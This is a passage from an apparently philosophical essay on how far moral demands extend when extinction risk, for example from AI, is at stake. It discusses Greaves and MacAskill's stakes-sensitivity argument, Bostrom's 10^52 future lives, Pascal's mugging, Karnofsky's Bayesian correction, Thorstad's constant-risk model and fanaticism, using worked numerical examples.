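Mogensen notes that Murphy's condition applies only going forward, so it gives us no complaint against earlier generations for leaving us with nuclear weapons and weak institutions. The condition rests on the idea that other people's duties are still theirs to fulfil, and the dead can no longer fulfil theirs.

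If we count only the 8.2 billion people now alive, each person's fair share is modest. The demands become huge only when we add the value of everyone who might live later.

### When the stakes rise

In wartime, a government may ration luxuries, separate families and send people into danger. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, use examples like these to argue that ordinary prerogatives give way when enough is at stake. Their stakes-sensitivity argument has two premises:

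1. When the stakes are very high, there are no serious side-constraints (prohibitions such as the one against torture), and the personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, we ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. The most important decisions facing us today are like this.

They conclude that we ought to choose such an option in those decisions, which they think means putting the far future first. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* calls their principle "extremely modest", and it is modest in one way, because it leaves room for absolute permissions, such as always being allowed to save your own child. But someone who has spent her whole career on something she loves may not think giving it up is minor.

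The argument is most convincing when a donor has already decided how much to give. Giving the same $1,000 to a better cause requires little or no extra sacrifice, so she can hardly appeal to a prerogative. A limit on how much she must give also doesn't justify indifference about where the money goes. Greaves and MacAskill admit that the case is less clear when the question is how much she should give in total. They do not say where the limit lies, only that society and most individuals in rich countries are nowhere near it.

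It is also unclear whether we should consider the stakes of AI policy as a whole, which include humanity's survival, or those of a single gift. On the test case's assumptions, a $1,000 gift saves only 0.82 of a life in expectation, which looks much more like saving one child from a pond than fighting a world war. Greaves and MacAskill reply to a similar worry with the case of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. He would hardly change any other person's prospects, yet he may have to fight because so much depends on the war. But his duty could also come from a duty to do his fair share, which would limit how much he owes. They also acknowledge that he isn't leaving many identified people to die in order to fight.

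Heikkinen thinks Greaves and MacAskill can't accommodate people who refuse to add up small claims and should argue against them instead. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen examines a further difficulty. Our choices now affect which people will exist later, so a worse future may not be worse for anyone in particular. This difficulty is no reason to ignore the 8.2 billion people already alive.

### A child of your own

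The child in the pond is a stranger's, and Barry (2012), in *How Much for the Child?*, stipulates that the rescuer has not promised to look after the child and has no special role. This matters because, if the child were hers, few people would doubt that she must sacrifice much more to save it. Most of us think the same kind of tie permits a father to pay for his daughter's operation instead of using the money to save several strangers.

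Special duties normally compete with helping strangers, so a parent with little to spare has a good reason for a low limit on how much help they owe. Such duties also support some partiality towards people nearer to us in time. *The only ethical argument for positive δ?* (Mogensen, 2022) considers whether we may care more about nearer generations because they are closer kin, and *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd, 2021) argues that nearness in time alone strengthens the duty to save someone. Neither idea would make the deaths of people alive today count for less.

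Human extinction would kill the parent's own children along with everyone else. For a family of four, the 0.1-point cut in risk is worth $28,000 at $7 million per life, so a parent who cared about nobody outside her home would still want the policy. This gives her a good agent-relative reason to vote for a tax that everyone pays to fund prevention. Her agent-relative reason to donate alone is much weaker. If a $1,000 gift lowers the risk by one in ten billion, it is worth about a quarter of a cent to her family, and a smoke alarm would protect them far better.

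### Who has a ceiling?

A private donor can set a fixed limit on what she owes, such as $80 or a tenth of her income, and she needn't raise it every time she hears that more people are in danger. If she gives only $80 a year and has plenty left, the arguments above suggest that her limit is too low. But however much she gives, the number of lives at stake still matters when she chooses between safety research and malaria nets.

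A government can do much more without asking much of anyone, because it collects from everybody. Taking at most $80 from each of 130 million households could raise $10.4 billion, slightly more than the AI programme costs. Taxes also solve the problem of John, who has to pay even if he is unwilling. The full $400 billion package would cost about $1,200 per American over a decade, which is well above $80 but much less than the price of a candied apple every day. By 1971 Britain had given £14.75 million to the refugees and spent over £275 million on developing Concorde. It could have given the refugees more without leaving any family destitute.

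A company that creates a danger can't excuse itself by appealing to a limit on how much people must give. Even people who think we have no duty to help strangers accept a duty not to harm them. Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* argues that the pond case refutes their view, because it would allow us to watch the child drown. But their view still forbids pushing the child in, and having rescued a hundred children doesn't make it permissible to drown one.

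Suppose that releasing a new AI system would raise the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. That would add 8.2 million expected deaths, as many as the test-case policy would prevent. A company that holds the system back may lose a great deal of money, but it is refraining from endangering people who haven't agreed to the risk, not making a donation.

The duty not to endanger others isn't absolute. We let people drive even though it puts pedestrians at some risk, partly because the risk from each journey is tiny and nearly everybody benefits from roads. An AI company could similarly argue that its system will cure diseases. But at $7 million per life, the added risk costs each American $7,000, so the system would have to be worth at least that much to each of them for the exchange to look fair, and they might still reasonably want to be asked. The company also can't use Greaves and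 MacAskill's argument to override their objections for the sake of a much better future, because that argument applies only where there are no serious side-constraints.

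## Claims about 10^52 future lives

The extreme demands in the last section rested on Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10^16 future people, which assumes that a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he also considers a civilisation that settles space and runs minds as software, which he thinks could support the equivalent of at least 10^52 human lives. Even giving that figure only a 1 per cent chance of being right, he calculates that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would do a hundred billion times as much good as saving a billion people.

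That cut comes to 10^−20, so the multiplication is

10^52 × 0.01 × 10^−20 = 10^30 lives

But a hundred billion times a billion is only 10^20. A reader who redid the calculation in a forum post, *help me understand this expected value calculation*, also got 10^30 and assumed that the mistake was their own. The mistake is Bostrom's, since *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) quotes his sentence with the same numbers. It understates his case by a factor of ten billion, although most readers will find either number equally impressive.

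In the test case, a 0.1-point cut in extinction risk costs $10 billion, so at the same rate a cut of 10^−20 costs a hundred-thousandth of a cent. The 0.1-point cut would save 10^47 future lives in expectation. Compared with that, the 8.2 million living people it would also save, and anyone a donor could help in a hospital, would be far too few to matter.

### Pascal's wallet

Long before publishing that sentence, Bostrom wrote about a man who loses his money to an argument of the same form. He took the idea from Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill a number of simulated people far too large to write out. On a common way of assigning probabilities, a hypothesis becomes less likely only as its description gets longer, and a short description can specify an enormous number. The number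 of victims can therefore grow much faster than the probability of the threat shrinks.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells this as a conversation between a mugger who has forgotten his gun and Blaise Pascal, the mathematician who argued that we should bet on God's existence. Pascal has ten livres, which are worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension and asks how likely it is that he has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life.

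10^18 days × 10^−16 = 100 days

Pascal gives up one day's happiness for an expected hundred, and hands over his wallet.

Pascal had reasoned better a minute earlier. He thought there might be one chance in 1,000 that the mugger would bring back ten times the money the next day, and that a promise of 2,000 times the money was much less likely to be kept. His mistake was to give magical promises of every size the same probability. If he had assumed that the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, no promise would have justified handing over the wallet.

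Bostrom's argument about the future relies on an even smaller probability than the mugger's. Multiplying a 1 per cent chance that his estimate of future lives is correct by a 10^−20 reduction in existential risk gives 10^−22, a million times smaller than the mugger's one in 10 quadrillion. The evidence can distinguish the two arguments. We know that people exist, that they have descendants and that there are other stars, whereas Pascal has only the mugger's pale face and black clothes to go on.

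Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* removes much of this difference. His mugger meets a descendant of Pascal in a pub and wants him to buy a pint of beer. He appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and to the minute chance that any everyday act will affect it. If buying the pint has a one in 10^40 chance of preventing extinction, and 10^50 lives are at stake in expectation, then buying it saves ten billion lives in expectation.

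The objection that buying the pint is just as likely to cause extinction as to prevent it works only if the two chances cancel almost exactly. If prevention is more likely by even one in 10^45, the pint is still worth 100,000 lives. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that multiplied probabilities by lives, with no way to recognise an absurd result, would base every decision on such tiny differences.

He later complained that people had started using "Pascal's Mugging" for any appeal to high stakes, even when the probability was not low. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares the case for reducing large risks with the case for voting, which few people consider a mugging.

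### When a bigger claim deserves a smaller response

In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell tries to show why Pascal should keep his wallet. He imagines a man who can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit. The man makes a wild guess that giving $1,000 to medical research could save two lives. If he gives that guess as much weight as what he can see, he should let the child drown.

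Karnofsky's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what we believed before we saw the estimate. The website BeerAdvocate does this by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, 3.66. A beer with three real reviews of five stars then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. The first beer has better reviews, but three are too few to show that it is the better beer.

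For charities, Karnofsky uses bell curves. Suppose our prior for the value of a donation has a mean of 0, which stands for an average use of the money, and a spread (standard deviation) of 1. Someone then gives us an estimate *x* with an error of *s*. Bayes's rule tells us to average the two, weighting each by one divided by the square of its spread. The result is

corrected value = x / (1 + s²)

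If the error stays the same, larger estimates still justify larger responses. But the error of a rough guess tends to grow with the guess. Someone who values a project at 1,000 on the basis of several doubtful assumptions could easily be wrong by 500. If the error *s* is half the estimate *x*, the formula becomes x / (1 + x²/4).

| Estimate | Corrected value if the error is always 1 | If the error is half the estimate | If the error equals the estimate |
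|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

In the third column, a claim of 1,000 deserves less than a hundredth of the response that a claim of 2 does. An estimate of 1,000 with an error of 500 is about seven times as likely if the true value is 1,000 as if it is 0, but on this prior a value of 1,000 starts out less likely than 0 by a factor with over 200,000 digits. The estimate is also almost equally likely whether the true value is 0 or 1, so it gives us hardly any reason to shift our belief among the values we already found plausible.

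The correction is smaller when there is more independent evidence. A hundred independent estimates of 10, each with an error of 10, justify a corrected value of 5, instead of the 0.1 justified by a single estimate. But Karnofsky warns that different estimates of a charity's value are rarely independent, because they tend to rely on the same data and simplifications.

This is a good reason for a response to weaken as a number grows, and it explains why a sensible person who might lend a stranger bus fare will walk away if the stranger promises to make her a billionaire. But it fits only some of the judgments people make. The Atlanta survey needs a different explanation, because it was believable that 200,000 birds were dying in oil ponds.

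### Thin tails and fat tails

The result depends heavily on the prior. In the comments on a follow-up post, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Carl Shulman objected to using a bell curve as the prior. On a bell curve, the chance that a charity is four standard deviations better than the typical one is less than one in tens of thousands, and the chance that it is seven better is about one in hundreds of billions. With that prior, no evidence could convince us that a charity was 100 times as good as one in the top tenth, because a hoax would always be more likely. Yet smallpox vaccination and Norman Borlaug's work on high-yield crops seem to have been about that good.

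Shulman adds a "Charity Doomsday Argument". If humanity has a reasonable chance of a huge future, then some past projects, such as tracking dangerous asteroids, did an immense amount of good. If our prior rules out immensely good projects, we have to conclude that humanity has no such future. He finds it implausible that we could learn from our intuitions about charities that humanity is almost certainly doomed.

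The alternative is a prior with a heavier tail, under which very large values are rare but not practically impossible. Suppose a project is worth either *x* or nothing, and the evidence for it is ten times as likely if it is worth *x* as if it is worth nothing, however large *x* is. The table shows the project's corrected value under three priors.

| Claimed value x | Prior probability 1 in x² | Prior probability 1 in x | Prior probability 1 in √x |
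|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9 | 53 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 917 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 10 | 9,900 |

So a larger claim should get a smaller response if its prior probability shrinks faster than 1/x, and a larger response if it shrinks more slowly. If it shrinks at exactly 1/x, the response levels off at about 10. The fall in Karnofsky's model therefore requires both proportional error and a prior whose tail thins quickly enough.

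Karnofsky replied that a log-normal prior, a bell curve over the number of digits rather than the number itself, would give the same broad picture. Toby Ord thought that even this prior had too thin a tail, and doubted that the error grows quite as fast as the estimate. A commenter on *how much do you believe your results* argues that in a large trial the error needn't grow at all, because random error depends on the number of participants, so a large trial that finds a huge effect needs little correction. This is right for trials of bed nets, but doesn't help with estimates about the next billion years, which no trial can test.

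The smallpox and asteroid examples are good evidence that some projects are hundreds or thousands of times better than most. They are much weaker evidence about how likely a project is to be worth 10^30 lives, because that is far beyond anything we have measured. A prior that fits every charity in history could imply either that Bostrom's reduction in risk is worth almost nothing or that it is worth more than everything else put together. Karnofsky has since said that his correction defeats only appeals that rely on the size of the stakes and offer no good argument that the work will succeed, not the case for reducing existential risk in general.

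### How likely is anyone to matter that much?

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for making the prior probability of a claim inversely proportional to the number of people at stake. A stranger who offers you the chance to decide the fate of *N* people is also claiming that you are in a very unusual position. Only a few people can each be solely responsible for what happens to *N* others, so most people in such a world must be among those affected. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) calls this reduction in probability a leverage penalty and, with generous definitions, puts the chance that a random person has such influence at no more than 100/*N*.

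The size of the claim then cancels out. If the rest of the mugger's story has a probability of one in a quadrillion, paying him saves at most

N × (100 / N) × 10^−15 = 10^−13 lives

whether he names a million victims or a number too large to write out. Only better evidence for the story can raise this figure. On this view, the flat response that looks like an error in surveys is the correct response to a stranger who claims that you alone can save *N* people.

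Ordinary evidence can easily overcome the penalty in everyday cases. An engineer who inspects a dam above a city of a million people is also in an unusual position, but she can see the crack in the dam. Similarly, a head of government has excellent evidence that they hold that office.

The prior improbability of affecting many lives is harder to overcome when the numbers are astronomical. In Yudkowsky's version of the story, the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (a one followed by 10^100 zeros) and opens a burning portal in the sky to prove his power. The man he approaches still refuses to pay, because no experience a human brain could have would be strong enough evidence. Later, a colleague shows the same man equations that perfectly explain dark energy. He rejects them because they imply that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants. As in Shulman's problem, he is using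 a moral calculation to settle a question of physics.

Yudkowsky thinks evidence can overcome the leverage penalty when the cosmic numbers are smaller. If humanity's future contained 10^80 lives, the penalty for being among the 100 billion people who have lived so far would be about 10^−68. Offsetting that would take 226 bits of evidence, as much as correctly guessing 226 coin tosses, and our eyes take in far more than this every second. But what we see would be just as likely if humanity were about to die out, so it arguably shows only that we live early in human history, not that anyone will come after us. Yudkowsky found the leverage penalty unsatisfying but couldn't think of a better prior.

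### One more century

One can also accept large numbers in principle but deny that preventing extinction now would secure that many future lives. If humanity survives this century's dangers, it still has to survive the next century, and millions of centuries after that. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that advocates of reducing existential risk often overlook this.

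Suppose that each century humanity survives has value *v*, and that the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. If humanity gets through this one, the expected value of its future, counting this century, is

v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v / r

Now suppose that we remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leave later risks as they are. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r, so the gain is

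f × r × v / r = f × v

The value of removing a given share of this century's risk does not depend on how high the risk is. Removing a tenth of it is worth a tenth of one century, and removing all of it is worth exactly one century, however many centuries could follow. When the risk is higher, a tenth of it is a larger reduction, but the future we protect is correspondingly shorter.

In the test case, the period is a decade. With 8.2 billion people alive, a decade contains 82 billion years of life. If the population stayed the same and the risk never changed, a cut of 0.1 percentage points would have these effects:

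| Risk of extinction in every decade | Share of this decade's risk removed | Expected length of the future if we survive this decade | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 100 years | 820 million |
| 1% | 10% | 1,000 years | 8.2 billion |
| 0.1% | 100% | 10,000 years | 82 billion |

If the risk stays at 10 per cent, the gain equals 8.2 million lives of 100 years each. This includes the remaining years of people now alive, so future generations add rather little. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is very high and will last therefore has less reason to invoke a vast future than someone who thinks the risk is low.

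Thorstad also criticises Bostrom's smaller claim, that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million of his 10^16 future lives. This is true only if Bostrom means the risk over the whole billion years, or ten million centuries. Even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long requires a risk of about two in a million per century. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, but his formula gives 1.8.) Many advocates put the present risk at 15 to 20 per cent a century, so the apparently tiny improvement means cutting the risk in every century by a factor of about 100,000.

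Thorstad also corrects a published estimate of biosecurity's cost-effectiveness by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who assume that $250 billion would reduce the risk from biological catastrophes by 1 per cent. On their most favourable figures, this saves a year of life for 12.5 cents. If the total risk is 20 per cent a century, the cost rises to $50, because other dangers will probably end humanity long before most of those years arrive. If the money also reduces only this century's risk, the cost rises to $250. The best health charities can save a year of life for about $100. The remaining mistake he discusses is assuming a large, stable population, when standard demographic models give a significant chance that it will fall well below a billion.

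The main reply is that the risk may not be constant. What Thorstad calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis holds that the risk is high now but will soon fall permanently to a very low level. If it falls to *q* after this century, the gain becomes f × r × v / q. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and one in a million in each later century. Removing 1 per cent of the present risk would then be worth 2,000 centuries instead of a hundredth of a century.

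Someone who gives this hypothesis only a 1 per cent chance should still expect a gain of about 20 centuries, so it isn't enough to answer that the hypothesis is probably false. But she would need a reason to think that the risk could fall so far and stay there. Settling other planets might protect people from asteroids, but it would protect them less from a hostile AI that could follow them. Thorstad's result is compatible with a long future, but it shows that the vast estimates of future lives depend on a claim about safety in distant centuries, which is much harder to support than a claim about danger in this one.

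### Fifty thousand trades

Even if all these doubts leave some chance of 10^52 lives, we might refuse to let that chance decide what we do. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that any such refusal has unwelcome consequences. They imagine that you are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers you a better one, for ten years, with a 99.9 per cent chance of working. He keeps offering tickets, each worth ten times as many years as the last but with a 0.1 per cent smaller chance of working.

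Each trade looks worth making. After 100 trades, your ticket is for 10^100 years and still has a 90 per cent chance of working. After 50,000, it is for 10^50,000 years, but its chance of working is less than one in 10^21, so you will almost certainly die tonight.

Beckstead and Thomas call a person reckless if she makes every trade and timid if she stops, because stopping means turning down a far longer life to avoid a tiny extra risk. She could instead say that each ticket is better than the one before but the first is better than the last. Her preferences would then be intransitive, and the devil could charge her a small fee to swap the last ticket for the first and start again.

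A bound on value makes a person timid. Suppose she values *n* years of life at 1,000n / (1,000 + n), which never reaches 1,000. She stops after six trades, with a 99.4 per cent chance of a million years, which seems sensible. A bound also defeats Bostrom's calculation. If the future is worth at most a trillion lives, reducing the risk of extinction by 10^−20 is worth at most a hundred-millionth of a life. But if the badness of deaths followed the same formula, she would rather accept a 99.9 per cent chance that ten million people die than let one million die for certain. That is hard to defend, because nine million more people would almost certainly die.

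The philosopher Bradley Monton would ignore probabilities below some threshold, and suggests about one in two quadrillion for himself. That threshold would let Pascal refuse the mugger. Monton's view fits how people live, since they ignore the chance of a meteorite strike when they plan a picnic. But there is no obvious reason to choose one threshold over another, and small risks can add up. The risk of a fatal injury on a single car journey is about one in ten million. A driver who ignored it every time would never wear a seat belt, although over 50,000 journeys the risk is about one in 200. So we should at least apply the threshold to the combined risk of all the journeys.

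Petra Kosonen argues that such thresholds don't defeat longtermism, partly because many people can act together. On the test case's assumptions, ten million donors who each give $1,000 lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, or one in ten billion per donor. If they all ignore probabilities below one in a billion, none will give, and together they will have ignored a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing extinction.

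Doubt about which moral theory is correct raises a similar problem. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) imagine a firefighting robot that gives a strict moral theory only 1 per cent credence. The strict theory attaches numbers to its prohibitions that are thousands of times larger than the other theory's, so it dictates what the robot does if the robot averages the two. They propose that the robot should follow the median verdict instead. The median works for moral theories but would be a bad way to handle ordinary risks. A 10 per cent risk of extinction leaves the median outcome unchanged, so someone who considered only the median would do nothing about it.

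Tarsney offers a more principled way to decline long shots. On his view, we are required to choose one option over another only if the first stochastically dominates the second, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. This sounds too weak to be useful. For example, neither a certain rescue of one person nor a one in ten chance of saving 20 dominates the other, because the rescue is more likely to save at least one person but only the gamble could save more.

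But Tarsney points out that someone who cares about the total value in the world doesn't know what that total is. For any level the total might reach, the certain rescue makes the difference if the total would otherwise fall short by up to one life. The gamble makes the difference if the shortfall is up to 20 lives and the gamble pays off. If all these shortfalls are about equally likely, the gamble is twice as likely to make the difference (0.1 × 20 = 2). If that holds for every level, the gamble dominates, and we must take it. So in everyday cases Tarsney's rule often agrees with expected value.

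Tarsney's view can permit us to refuse Bostrom's bet, because a gamble can't raise the chance that the world's total reaches a given level by more than the gamble's own probability of success. Suppose our uncertainty about that total spans about 10^15 lives. A certain rescue of 1,000 people then raises the chance of reaching a given level by about 10^−12. A gamble with a 10^−22 chance of success can't match that, whatever the prize, so we may choose the rescue. Tarsney thinks we may also rationally choose the gamble. The disadvantage of this view is that our duties depend on how uncertain we are. If our uncertainty spanned 10^40 lives instead, Bostrom's bet could become compulsory.

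Hayden Wilkinson, who defends fanaticism (the view that any chance, however tiny, is worth taking if the prize is big enough), turns this into an argument against people who always refuse such bets. Suppose a woman would refuse a certain long shot if she knew how much value there was elsewhere in the world, whatever the amount. If she is uncertain enough about the amount, the long shot dominates, and she has to accept it. She then accepts a bet that she knows she would reject if she learned the amount, whatever it turned out to be. Studying ancient history could change her decision, even though she can already predict the change.

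This is a serious problem for people who always refuse, but fanaticism also faces one. The usual practical argument for maximising expected value is that it gives the best results over many independent choices. When the chance of success is 10^−20, the number of choices needed is enormous. If all 8.2 billion people made one attempt every second, the first success would take almost 400 years on average. Someone who follows Wilkinson has to accept that her life's work, and the work of everyone who agrees with her, will almost certainly achieve nothing. It seems reasonable to say that she is permitted to make that choice but not required to.

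### When the probability is one in a thousand

These replies are strongest against an argument that multiplies an unmeasured future population by a chance too small to measure. They have less force against the test-case policy, which saves 8.2 million people in expectation even if we count only people alive today, whose number comes from censuses.

Its chance of making the difference is one in 1,000, about two trillion times Monton's threshold. People who refuse to act on such probabilities would have to give up smoke alarms and most vaccinations. The donor's chance of one in ten billion is still 200,000 times the threshold, and Kosonen's point about acting together applies to it. If an employee or official relies on a chain of unlikely events, her chance may be nearly small enough to reasonably ignore, but that is because she can do so little, not because so many people are in danger.

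Karnofsky's correction does apply to the policy, because the 0.1 points are a rough estimate. Suppose a sceptic's prior for programmes of this kind has a mean of zero and a spread of 0.01 percentage points, and that the estimate of 0.1 points has an error of 0.05. The estimate is then ten times the spread of her prior and twice its own error, so the third column of the first table implies that she should expect a reduction of 0.38 × 0.01 points. That would save about 315,000 people instead of 8.2 million, which could easily change whether the policy is worth $400 billion. But the same programme would save only 0.08 of a life in a village of 2,000, so its value after the correction is still proportional to the number of people it protects.
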